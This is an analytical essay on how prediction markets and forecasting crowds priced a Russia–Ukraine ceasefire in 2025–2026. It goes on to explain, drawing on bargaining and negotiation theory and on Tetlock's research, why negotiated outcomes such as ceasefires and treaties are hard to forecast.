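Trump promised during his campaign to end the war within 24 hours of taking office. After he won, Polymarket traders put the chance that he would end it in his first 90 days as high as 53%, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Bookmakers changed bets on the end of the war* (2025). They were more hopeful about a longer contract, which covered a ceasefire at any time in 2025. The table shows that contract's price over time. The third column converts each price to the chance of a ceasefire within a full year, assuming a constant hazard rate.

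| Date in 2025 | Price | Implied yearly chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 71% | 71% | 0.50 |
| 12 January | 56% | 57% | 0.31 |
| 13 February, after a Trump–Putin call | 70% | 74% | 0.49 |
| Mid-March, after Ukraine accepted a 30-day truce | 79% | 85% | 0.62 |
| 9 April | 47% | 58% | 0.22 |
| 15 August, day of the Alaska summit | 40% | 74% | 0.16 |
| 18 October, after Zelensky's White House visit | 18% | 62% | 0.03 |

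Benzinga's *Can Donald Trump End The War In Ukraine?* reports the mid-March peak. The price began to fall on 18 March, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Bookmakers no longer believe in the end of the war this year* (2025). That day Putin told Trump by phone that he would pause attacks on energy facilities, but he did not accept a full truce. Starting in May, Russian and Ukrainian delegations met again in Istanbul, where they agreed to exchange prisoners but not to stop fighting.

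On the day Trump met Putin in Alaska, UNN's *Chances of a ceasefire this year are estimated at 40%* reported that traders were also betting on the length of their handshake. After the meeting, Trump dropped his demand for a ceasefire first and adopted Putin's preference for negotiating a full peace deal, according to *Trump moves away from Ukraine war ceasefire demand and seeks peace deal* (Tandon, 2025). The summit therefore made a ceasefire in 2025 less likely, even if it brought a peace treaty closer. OSW (2025), a Warsaw think tank, considered Putin's reception a major political victory for Moscow whatever came of the talks.

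The price fell from 71% on New Year's Day to 40% on 15 August, the day of the summit, mostly because less of the year was left. At a constant rate, a 71% chance over a full year is equivalent to a 38% chance over the remaining 139 days. Traders were evidently about as hopeful on the day of the summit as they had been on New Year's Day.

Forecasters on other sites were much less hopeful by then. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a ceasefire in 2025 an 11% chance on 22 August, a week after the summit. (This is calculated from the December forecast and the change since August, both listed in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.) Forecasts for Metaculus' *Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?* (2024) fell from 30% to 24% some time before September, then to 6% in mid-September and 3% in early November.

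Part of the gap between these sites and Polymarket came from the rules. RAND required a ceasefire to take effect, while Polymarket's ceasefire contracts usually required only an agreement. The cost of tying up money keeps prices for distant events too high, but it can't explain much of the gap, since a trader who bought "no" at 82 cents on 18 October earned 22% in under eleven weeks. Traders passed up that return because many of them thought a ceasefire might come.

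Metaculus forecasters also seem to have been more consistent across deadlines. In mid-September 2025, the crowd on *If Trump is re-elected, will he achieve a bilateral ceasefire* (anna.k.hennig and pashka24, 2024) gave a 65% chance of a ceasefire or peace agreement within Trump's term, and in early November it gave 50%. These figures imply yearly chances of 27% and 19%, and the crowd's forecasts for the end of 2025 imply 19% and 17%. A reader who saw only the 65% for Trump's term and the 6% for the end of 2025 might have thought that they contradicted each other.

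### Talks and a three-day truce in 2026

In late November 2025 the White House pressed Ukraine to accept a new peace proposal. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reproduces a CBS headline from that week reporting that Ukraine had agreed, with only "minor details" to settle. The same report said that Russia had not commented on the terms and that its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had called talk of a deal "premature". Online.ua's *Bets are being made on the Russian Federation's war against Ukraine*, from the same month, reported that traders put the price of a comprehensive peace agreement by the end of the year at 5%.

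Trump brokered a three-day truce for 9–11 May 2026, around Russia's Victory Day, and an exchange of 1,000 prisoners from each side. Each government soon accused the other of violations, and the fighting resumed. In mid-June Polymarket traders put the chance of a ceasefire lasting at least ten days at 3% by the end of that month, 19.5% by the end of October and 31.5% by the end of the year (CryptoSlate's *Russia x Ukraine Ceasefire by…?*, 2026). These prices imply a monthly chance of about 5% from July to October and 8% in November and December. By August the prices for October and December had fallen to 8% and 16% (Polymarket's *Russia x Ukraine Ceasefire by...?*).

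Another August contract, Polymarket's *Russia x Ukraine Peace Parlay*, traded at 6%. It paid out only if there was a ceasefire, Ukraine promised not to join NATO and a peace deal was signed, all in 2026. Together, the two contracts' prices suggest that traders saw about a three-in-eight chance that a ceasefire would come with a full settlement by the end of the year. This is only a rough estimate because the contracts defined a ceasefire differently.

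Talks resumed in the autumn. Russian, Ukrainian and US negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees. The Ukrainian delegate Davyd Arakhamia said afterwards that the sides could reach a resolution before the end of the year (Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026)).

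On 7 December the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said there were no plans for another round of talks before the new year, though he thought it too early to call the process stalled (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026). On 4 December, after a meeting of European, Ukrainian and US officials, the European Commission declared its side "fully prepared for peace talks" (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). Europe has proposed separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security (Nowakowsky, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, 2026). Russia and its opponents still disagree about whether a ceasefire should come first. On 6 December France and the three Baltic states called for an immediate ceasefire so that peace talks could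 begin, while the Kremlin says it wants a peace rather than a temporary truce.

### How far news moved the prices

The table shows six cases where a report gives a Polymarket price before and after diplomatic news. The last column is the factor by which the odds changed, where a price of 64% means odds of 64 to 36. A factor of 1.3 means that traders thought the news was 1.3 times as likely if the event in the contract was going to happen as if it was not.

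| News | Contract | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump–Putin call, 12 February 2025 | Ceasefire in 2025 | 64% | 70% | 1.3 |
| The same call | War over in Trump's first 90 days | 28% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Ukraine accepts a 30-day truce, March 2025 | War over in Trump's first 90 days | 23% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Trump–Putin call, 29 April 2026 | Ceasefire by 30 June 2026 | 8% | 9.5% | 1.2 |
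| Putin announces a short truce, 4 May 2026 | Ceasefire by 30 June 2026 | 10% | 8.5% | 0.8 |
| Putin meets a US envoy, October 2026 | Talks by 31 December 2026 | 37% | 64% | 3.0 |

Traders treated a call between presidents as weak evidence of a ceasefire, which seems about right. They treated a meeting with an envoy as strong evidence that talks would follow. The market probability of talks jumped to 64% in October (Mann (2026), *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Jump to 64%*) and had reached 90% by 2 November (Martinez (2026), *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Hit 90%*). The Abu Dhabi round began eight days later, giving these forecasts Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.01.

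The two rows from spring 2026 come from *Market Reaction to Trump-Putin Call and Ceasefire Odds* and *Understanding the Market Response to the Russia-Ukraine Ceasefire Announcement* (both Miller, 2026). In the second, the market price of a ceasefire fell on the day Putin announced a holiday truce. Traders apparently saw that truce as a substitute for a longer one, as they had with the energy truce of March 2025.

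None of the gains on the ceasefire contracts lasted. The contract for a ceasefire in 2025 was 23 points lower eight weeks after the February call, and the 90-day contract, which traded at 37% in mid-March, was worthless by 20 April. But journalists write about prices on days when they jump, so news reports overstate how much prices usually move. The later losses also don't prove that traders overreacted, because any price rise must eventually reverse if the event never happens.

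AI systems overreacted more clearly. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave 21 language models simulated money to trade at live prices, including the price of a contract on a ceasefire in 2025. On 13 October, most of the models switched from "no" to "yes" after Zelensky said that the truce in Gaza brought hope for Ukraine, and after reports that the United States had helped Kyiv strike Russian energy targets. The market price barely moved. Four days later Zelensky visited the White House, the price rose to 18 cents, and the models that held "yes" made money. But "yes" paid nothing ten weeks later, so their profit did not show that they had forecast well.

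Polymarket traders have predicted talks better than ceasefires in other conflicts too. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) looks up the price one day before the first report of each of 208 unscheduled events in conflicts around the world. The median was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, and 32% for the 22 ceasefires. The sample contains only events that happened, so it can't show how often traders expected a ceasefire that never came. They did so many times in the war in Ukraine, which suggests that they have trouble telling whether a ceasefire is coming.

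### Whether forecasters were too hopeful

The Brier scores in the first table average about 0.20 over the year, assuming the price moved in a straight line between the listed dates and reached zero at the end. Even if the price dipped to 25% in midsummer, the average would be 0.18. A constant forecast of 45% would also have scored 0.20, and a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01.

That comparison favours the low forecast because the outcome is known. If the two sides had agreed a truce in December, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.81. The 10% forecast had a better expected score than the 45% forecast only if the true chance of a ceasefire was below 27.5%, the midpoint between them. Good Judgment's forecast from 2022 implied roughly that chance for an average year, so a forecaster who relied on it had no strong reason to prefer 10% to 45%.

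A longer series of forecasts gives a better test. Good Judgment put the chance of peace by November 2024 at 45%. Polymarket traders put the chance of a ceasefire in 2025 at 71% at the start of that year, and in June 2026 they put the chance of one by the end of October at 19.5%. These periods don't overlap, so if each forecast was right when it was made, the chance of no peace or ceasefire in any of them was roughly 0.55 × 0.29 × 0.805, or 13%. Using Polymarket's price from 12 January 2025 instead of the one from the start of the year raises this to 19%. Forecasters as a group were probably too hopeful, but bad luck would explain the record almost as well.

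Officials were more optimistic than any forecasting crowd. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, wanted an agreement within 100 days, and in October 2025 an envoy of Putin's believed the war would be over within a year. Both dates have passed. Negotiators have reasons to sound optimistic, so Arakhamia's hope for a resolution by New Year also deserves skepticism.

Some named analysts did better. Improve the News' *Will Russia and Ukraine publicly agree to a cessation of hostilities* collects their statements. In February 2026, for example, the Russia specialist Tatiana Stanovaya said there would be no final settlement "either now or in the foreseeable future". Ten months later she is still right, but her forecast has no deadline, and a ceasefire without a settlement would not contradict it.

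Forecasts of a ceasefire are still high by the standard of the war so far. On 5 November 2026, traders put the chance of a ceasefire by the end of 2027 at 44%, down nine points in a day (Mann 2026, *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%*). That is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 40%, compared with the 26% implied by Good Judgment's forecast four years earlier.

### What counted as a ceasefire

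Russia and Ukraine have paused some of the fighting several times, so whether a forecast of a "ceasefire" came true depends on which pauses the question's writer counted.

For a ceasefire to count, the RAND Forecasting Initiative required a formal ban on artillery and missile strikes, ground assaults, bombing and naval attacks across all Ukrainian and Russian territory. A limited truce did not qualify, but a general one did, no matter how soon it broke down. Polymarket's contracts for 2026 excluded informal agreements and humanitarian pauses. They also excluded frameworks that outlined a future peace without a dated commitment to stop fighting, according to Orrery's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire by May 31, 2026?* The contract that CryptoSlate described also required the ceasefire to last ten continuous days, and the question on Improve the News requires more than 36 hours.

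The table applies three of these rules to three pauses. Only the May 2026 truce divides them.

| Pause | RAND (general truce, any length) | More than 36 hours | Ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy targets only, March 2025 | No | No | No |
| Russia's 30-hour Easter truce, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Three days, May 2026 | Probably yes | Probably yes | No |

Polymarket's contract on a ceasefire by 31 May 2026 closed with "no" dominant, although the three-day truce had ended three weeks before the deadline (Orrery). The same truce could have counted as a ceasefire on Metaculus. In March 2025, 271 forecasters on its question *When will there be a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement* (2023) had a median date of October 2025 and put a 75% chance on a date before the end of June 2026. If the truce counts, it fell within the period they thought most likely. Otherwise, their forecasts were far too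 early.

Rules on how long a ceasefire must last matter so much because forecasters expected any ceasefire to be short. In December 2025, RAND's crowd gave a 68% chance that a ceasefire starting that year would last less than 30 days (RAND Forecasting Initiative). The Metaculus forecast in September was 53%. Based on the 68% figure, keeping the 30-day condition that a RAND question writer dropped would have cut August's 11% forecast to about 4%.

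### Disputed results

Even a carefully worded contract needs someone to judge its outcome. On Polymarket, token holders vote on disputed outcomes and lose some of their tokens if they are in the minority, so each tries to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is usually the easiest guess. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how this system failed over the US–Ukraine mineral deal. In February 2025 the voters decided that an apparent agreement did not count. In March traders who held "yes" called for another vote while Polymarket's staff were away. Two minutes before voting closed, an employee told the voters that the answer should be "no", then saw that it was too late to change the result and switched to "yes".

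On 5 March, the market price implied an 80% chance of that agreement by the end of the month (Komersant Ukrainian's *Bets on the end of the war continue to grow* (2025)). The governments signed it on 30 April. The 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 under Polymarket's Yes ruling, but 0.64 if judged by the signing date.

Other disputes were about the meaning of a word or the accuracy of a map. Traders staked more than $100 million on whether Zelensky would wear a suit, more than they staked on a ceasefire in 2025. The voters changed sides several times before settling on "no". A contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. Hours before the deadline, its map showed the town as captured, and the contract paid out "yes". The advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit "unapproved"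 and dismissed a member of staff. Astral Codex Ten regards only the mineral deal as a real failure of the voting system and the rest as honest disagreements about ambiguous rules. Even so, a ceasefire contract that relies on reports of who is shooting at whom could be manipulated in the same way.

### Whether prices should inform policy

Fan and colleagues tested a proposal, which they attribute to an article in the US Army's intelligence bulletin, to use Polymarket odds as leading indicators of security threats. They found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, and most of the rest concerned whether it would. Timing is the more useful part for a government deciding whether to send ammunition this month. Because a single price mixes the two, Fan and colleagues recommend reading the prices for all the deadlines on one question together,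 as with the June 2026 prices above.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the broader objection that an analyst can explain a forecast and state how good the evidence is, while a price doesn't reveal whether traders were acting on inside information or on social media. It also argues that some uncertainties can never be reduced to consistent odds. This applies equally to an analyst who writes "unlikely", and prices at least leave a record that anyone can score against what happened.

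Its argument about bluffing is harder to answer. Governments at war deliberately send signals that raise or lower the apparent risk, and traders respond to them. In February and March 2025 the price of a ceasefire rose in response to phone calls and offers that the leaders had chosen to make public. An official who took the 79% as independent confirmation that diplomacy was working would have been mistaken, because the price reflected the governments' own announcements.

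A small trade can also move the price in a small market. On the day of a call between Trump and Putin in April 2026, a trade of $8,729 would have moved the price of the contract on a ceasefire by 30 June by five points, more than three times as much as the call did. The $73.8 million contract on a ceasefire in 2025 was presumably much harder to move, but for most of that year its price predicted the outcome no better.

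Astral Codex Ten had long argued that prediction markets would change society, but it doubts that they have done so yet. It suggests three possible reasons. The idea may not have caught on yet, since most news sources still don't cite the prices. A rise in a probability from 20% to 40% may change officials' plans only slightly. Or the markets may be about the wrong questions. The war in Ukraine fits the last explanation fairly well. Traders could bet on whether a ceasefire would come by a given date, but a government choosing between sanctions and concessions would need to know how each choice would change the chance of a ceasefire, which a single price doesn't show.

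## Why negotiated outcomes are hard to predict

Traders several times thought a ceasefire in Ukraine was likely, but the war continued. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union accepted terms that US officials had thought it would never accept. The table lists two forecasts from each of the six cases, chosen for prominence rather than at random. The last column shows only whether each forecast overestimated or underestimated how much the parties would agree.

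| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War arms control | Early 1980s: Moscow will never accept the zero option | Accepted in 1987 | Too little agreement |
| | November 1988: Moscow will refuse equal ceilings on conventional forces | Accepted six months later | Too little agreement |
| Climate summits | Early 2009: 59% of carbon market specialists expect Copenhagen to commit countries to further cuts | No such commitment | Too much agreement |
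| | September 2015: most experts expect Paris to set a vague emissions goal for 2100, or none | A goal of balancing emissions and removals | Too little agreement |
| Iran | January 2018: the nuclear deal will survive the year | The United States left in May | Too much agreement |
| | June 2021: 56% chance that the United States rejoins that year | It did not | Too much agreement |
| North Korea | Spring 2018: Trump and Kim will probably not meet by July | They met in June | Too little agreement |
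| | January 2019: full disarmament is unlikely | No disarmament so far | About right |
| US–Russian treaties | November 2020: 70% chance of extending or replacing New START | Extended | About right |
| | October 2025: 45% chance of renewing New START | It lapsed | Too much agreement |
| Russia–Ukraine | January 2025: 71% chance of a ceasefire that year | None | Too much agreement |
| | October 2026: 64% chance of talks by the end of the year | Held in November | About right |

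Five of the twelve forecasts overestimated agreement and four underestimated it, although a single outcome can't prove a 45% forecast wrong. A fixed correction, such as halving every stated chance of a deal, would have improved the first group and made most of the others worse. When forecasters overestimated agreement, a deal was usually in force or seemed close, and then one government declined to act. In three of the four cases where they underestimated it, a leader did something no predecessor had done.

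### What the other side hides

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why governments fail to find it. In its example, two states are dividing $100. War would cost each of them $20, and each has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each state is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

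Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not. Sharing this information would help both to find a deal, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get better terms. Suppose state A asks for less whenever state B threatens to fight. B then does best to threaten whether or not it would fight, so A learns nothing from the threats and should ignore them. In July 1914 the German state secretary wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

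Fearon concludes that a signal is informative only if a less determined government would be unwilling to send it. Gorbachev's unilateral troop cuts were such a signal, and many in Washington were wrong to discount his promise of them. Most of the public record of a negotiation consists of statements that a less determined government would make just as readily, so forecasters should give it little weight. But Fearon also cites work in which such statements help, by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously. This may be one reason traders have predicted talks better than ceasefires, though governments also tend to announce meetings in advance.

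Some private information is simply secret, such as the US–Iranian talks in Oman in 2013 or Yakovlev's advice to Gorbachev in 1987.

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which two governments may like the same terms and still not agree because one of them will later have a reason to break them. The dispute over who would defend Ukraine if Russia attacked again is an example. Outsiders can see this kind of problem as clearly as the negotiators can, so it helps explain long deadlocks but not surprises.

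### What public information leaves unexplained

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) extends Fearon's argument. Governments adjust their offers to whatever both sides can see. If one army is visibly losing, its government will settle for less and its enemy will ask for more, so the terms change but the chance of agreement need not. Governments misjudge each other only because of what they cannot see, and an outsider usually sees even less. Gartzke compares this to share prices, which already reflect public news and therefore move in response to surprises.

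If Gartzke is right, public information should be more useful for forecasting the terms of a deal than for forecasting whether there will be one. Graham Allison described the Singapore statement quite accurately beforehand, and two-thirds of the experts who made forecasts about Paris foresaw the agreement's legal form. But across all 13 Paris issues, the experts' average forecast was only about four points closer to the outcome than answering 50 on every issue would have been, so even the claim about terms has only modest support.

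Gartzke's proof seemed to show that half of all disputes that met Fearon's conditions would end in war. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected it. In the model, state A demands a share of the $100, and state B either accepts or fights. A does not know B's cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to C. Gartzke had assumed that A would demand what the average B would just accept. But A pays for a war too, so it asks for less. If war costs A an amount a, and a is no more than C, the chance of war is

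1/2 − a/(2C).

If C is $50 and a is $20, Gartzke's figure, the chance is 30%. With the same C, the chance is 40% if a is $10 and 10% if a is $40. Coletta and Gartzke point out that researchers cannot measure such costs well enough to know which of these chances to expect.

Even with the corrected number, the outcome of each dispute remains uncertain. Someone who knew the model and the $20 cost would forecast 30% for every such dispute, and reading more newspapers would not improve that forecast. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, and their average Brier score would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

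Real governments are less rational than the ones in the model, which gives outsiders a chance to predict outcomes better than leaders do. Gartzke quotes an earlier remark by Fearon that academics can out-predict leaders only if leaders have "significant cognitive biases". Leaders do seem to set deadlines too early, though partly on purpose. Gartzke also accepts that the theory is good at predicting peace, because most pairs of states lack either the means or a reason to fight. A treaty forecaster can likewise score well without predicting any treaties, by ruling out the many agreements that are unlikely to happen, such as a ban on producing fissile material while Pakistan blocks the talks.

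### A second negotiation at home

A government also has to get an agreement accepted in its own country. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) defines a country's win-set as the set of agreements that would be accepted at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, which is more likely when the win-sets are large. For Putnam, acceptance need not involve a vote. It can depend on any group whose consent the government needs, such as the Japanese military, which had a say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

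A small win-set makes a deal less likely but gives a negotiator more bargaining power, because the negotiator can refuse concessions by saying they would never be accepted at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that the treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Negotiators therefore gain by exaggerating how hard it would be to get a deal accepted at home, just as governments gain by exaggerating their willingness to fight.

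Negotiators may also hide their support for a deal. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended until the end to be reluctant about the stimulus, and only his closest advisers suspected that he favoured it. A forecaster who relied on public positions would have underestimated the chance of a deal.

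Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break a promise from one that cannot get it approved at home, which he calls involuntary defection. He notes that negotiators who knew exactly which agreements would be approved would never submit one that was going to fail. A failed ratification is therefore a surprise to the negotiators, and Gartzke makes a similar point about war. Obama avoided the risk of a failed ratification by not submitting the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal to the Senate as treaties, which left his successor free to abandon them.

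Domestic politics is easier to forecast than a rival's intentions when forecasters can count the votes. Good Judgment Open's crowd did well on Congress and on Iran's parliament in 2015. Putnam cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises it examined, and that understanding their internal bargaining significantly improved prediction. Outsiders rarely learn of such divisions in Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang in time to use them in a forecast.

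### Deadlines

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) examined experiments in which pairs of people had a fixed time to agree on how to divide a prize. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changes to the experiments affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. Lawsuits also settle late. In one sample from 1983, 70% of the cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. A forecaster who predicted that the cases still open 30 days before trial would not settle would have been wrong at least 70% of the time.

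Slow progress before a deadline is weak evidence of failure. In October 1987, for example, US and Soviet negotiators could not agree on a date for the summit at which Reagan and Gorbachev later signed the INF Treaty. But time pressure also causes failures. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* compared experiments with tighter and looser time limits and found more breakdowns under the tighter ones, especially between pairs whose opening proposals were further apart. Under tighter limits, last-minute agreements made up a larger share of all agreements, but not a larger share of all negotiations, including those that failed.

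Diplomats can usually move their own deadlines, unlike trial dates, which courts enforce. The negotiators with Iran missed four deadlines in 2014 and 2015 and still reached a deal. New START's expiry date was harder to move, and it led to a last-minute extension in 2021 but a breakdown in 2026. When the parties can move a deadline themselves, delay is the best guess. When they can't, both a late deal and a breakdown become more likely as the date approaches.

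### Ripe moments

William Zartman, who studies negotiation, argues that the timing of a peace proposal matters as well as its content. He calls a conflict "ripe" when both sides believe they are in a stalemate that hurts them and that a negotiated way out exists. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) treats ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for serious negotiations to begin.

Critics say that people recognise a ripe moment only once talks have succeeded. One of Zartman's own examples seems to support this. The US diplomat Chester Crocker, who spent years mediating over Angola and Namibia, wrote that the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987. He wrote this in a memoir published in 1992, after the talks had produced an agreement.

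Zartman denies that the idea is circular. He argues that researchers can look for ripeness without knowing the result by checking casualties and costs, leaders' complaints that they cannot go on, and their statements that the other side is ready to deal. But he concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come. He also holds that ripeness depends on whether the parties believe they are in a stalemate, even if the evidence suggests otherwise. Forecasters therefore need to know what leaders believe, which leaders have reasons to hide. The theory is compatible with both continued war in Ukraine and a ceasefire next month, depending on whether Moscow still thinks it can win.

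Recognising ripeness in advance would make forecasts more accurate. Suppose 10% of conflict-years end in a peace agreement, a quarter are ripe, and agreement is impossible in the rest. The chance of agreement in a ripe year is then 40%. A forecaster who could identify ripe years in advance would have an expected Brier score of 0.060, against 0.090 for one who could identify them only afterwards and so always forecast 10%.

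### Hidden preferences and single leaders

The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments surprised almost everyone. People who dislike a regime hide their dislike while opposition is dangerous. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the regime before that person will.

In Kuran's example, each of ten people joins a protest once a certain share of the group is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which makes 10%, and nobody follows. If a bad day at a government office lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins, then the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. But if the third person's threshold had been 30%, the same bad day would have produced only two protesters. Before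 the bad day, the two societies look identical because each has one protester. In a later poll, 76% of East Germans said the 1989 revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran was writing about crowds, but officials also hide their views. Schmidt did so in Bonn, and Douglas MacEachin of the CIA admitted that he would not have published a forecast of political change in the Soviet Union. A government may therefore look united behind a position that several of its members would drop if a colleague went first. The Politburo untied its package on missiles a day after Yakovlev's memorandum. That fits this idea but doesn't prove it, since Gorbachev may simply have made the decision himself.

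Polls can sample the millions of voters who decide an election, so mistakes about individual voters tend to average out. A decision to sign or leave a treaty may depend on one person, and a forecaster who misjudges that person may get the whole outcome wrong. Part of the uncertainty is about who will be in power, which can often be forecast. In November 1981, when Reagan proposed the zero option, Leonid Brezhnev was 74 and visibly ill. An average man of that age had roughly a 30% chance of dying within five years, so a forecast that Moscow would never accept should at least have allowed for a new leader.

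Knowing who will be in power is not enough to predict which agreements will be reached. During the 2020 campaign Biden said that he would rejoin the Paris Agreement, seek an extension of New START and return to the Iran deal if Iran complied again. He rejoined the Paris Agreement on his own authority on his first day. The New START extension needed Russia, which was already willing, and took six days. Returning to the Iran deal required Iran to agree on terms, and it never happened. A leader's promise seems to be better evidence of what will happen when fewer other governments have to cooperate.

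### Forecasts that change the talks

Forecasts of a negotiation, unlike forecasts of rain, may change the outcome, because negotiators may read them. Putnam writes that when negotiators expect a deal to fail at home, they may abandon talks before anyone votes. In the mid-1980s, German fears that Reagan could not get a budget cut passed were a key obstacle to economic coordination among Western governments. In 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders, warning that the next president could revoke a deal. Their forecast was correct, and they apparently hoped it would prevent the deal. A prediction of failure can also make a deal more likely, by frightening negotiators into concessions.

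Forecasts can still be accurate despite such effects. Suppose negotiators concede more when they expect success, so that the true chance of a deal is 20% plus half the probability a respected site publishes. A published forecast of 20% would make the true chance 30%, but a forecast of 40% would make it 40% and so be accurate. To find that figure, the forecaster has to know how strong the effect is, and nobody seems to have measured it. It is probably small for most crowd forecasts of treaties, because few officials are likely to read them.

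### Five steps at 70%

For a treaty to be in force on a given date, governments must have begun talks, settled a text, signed it, brought it into force and kept it. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. So a treaty can be unlikely even when every step is likely. Each step would need a chance of about 87% to give the treaty an even chance. Small errors in these estimates also compound. If each step has a 60% chance, the result is 8%, and at 80% it is 33%.

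The 70% must be the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose instead that each step's chance depends on whether the leaders want a deal, and there is a 50% chance that they do. If they do, each step has a 95% chance of succeeding, and if they don't, 45%. Each step taken alone still has a 70% chance, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵, or about 40%. Multiplying the five 70% figures would give only 17%.

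Governments can also skip a step or take another route, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991 when they withdrew short-range nuclear weapons in parallel without a treaty. If an independent second route has a 10% chance, the 17% rises to 25%. A forecast of a ratified treaty should leave out any route that doesn't lead to one.

### What remains predictable

Governments usually miss the deadlines they set for finishing a treaty. They did so with START I, the pandemic agreement and the plastics treaty, but finished the Ottawa landmine treaty and the Paris Agreement on time.

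When leaders announce a summit before their officials have settled the details, the resulting text tends to have little substance. Examples include the statements from Singapore in 2018 and Shenzhen in November 2026, the Copenhagen Accord, and the US–Iran memorandum, which postponed the nuclear terms. Trump and Kim signed nothing in Hanoi, so forecasters should also assign some probability to a walkout.

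Deadlock usually continues when one government has a veto and a stable reason to use it, as in negotiations over North Korea's weapons. But a forecast of continued deadlock gives no warning that the deadlock is about to end, as was the case with forecasts of "no treaty this year" on conventional forces in Europe.

Countries often leave agreements after a change of government, especially when one person can withdraw by signing an order. The United States left the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal after electing Trump, who had attacked both. But leaders also leave or suspend treaties without a change of government, as Trump did when he left the INF Treaty in the middle of a term and Putin did when he suspended New START after more than two decades as Russia's dominant leader.

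### Permanent limits and missing data

Bluffing probably sets a permanent limit on how accurately negotiations can be forecast. If researchers found a public sign that a government was bluffing, the other side could see it too and adjust its offers, and bluffers would learn to avoid giving it. Kuran's thresholds pose a similar problem, because people may not know their own until the moment comes. Forecasters also can't look up what a future leader will decide about a proposal that nobody has made yet.

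The other obstacles come largely from a lack of data. Nobody seems to rate every current war for ripeness each January and compare the ratings with what follows, though Zartman's indicators would allow it. A list of all official negotiating deadlines, including the forgotten ones, would show how often negotiators miss them and by how much. Researchers could measure how forecasts affect negotiators by showing them to some delegations and not others, if governments let them. Data on domestic factions is only partly available, since legislators vote in public but closed governments may not open their records for decades.

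A permanent limit on predictability restricts discrimination (telling which cases will have a given outcome) far more than calibration (giving probabilities that match how often outcomes occur). In Gartzke's corrected example, nobody could tell which disputes would end in war, but a forecaster who gave each of 100 disputes a 30% chance would expect about 30 wars.

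## The record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead

Almost every scored forecast in the six cases looked ahead two years or less. Researchers have scored very few that looked ahead ten years or more, as any forecast of a treaty by 2040 must. The published results of Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project hardly tested such forecasts, although commentators often cite the project as proof that long-range forecasts are worthless.

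In the 1980s Tetlock began a project that collected forecasts over almost 20 years from experts who typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, he recalls that nobody had predicted the direction in which Gorbachev took the Soviet Union, yet virtually everybody could explain it afterwards. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes how each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. It reports that the experts did barely better than someone who gave every outcome a 33% chance, though they beat undergraduates, and that they were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it.

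The forecasters' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock called people who combine many small ideas "foxes" and people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

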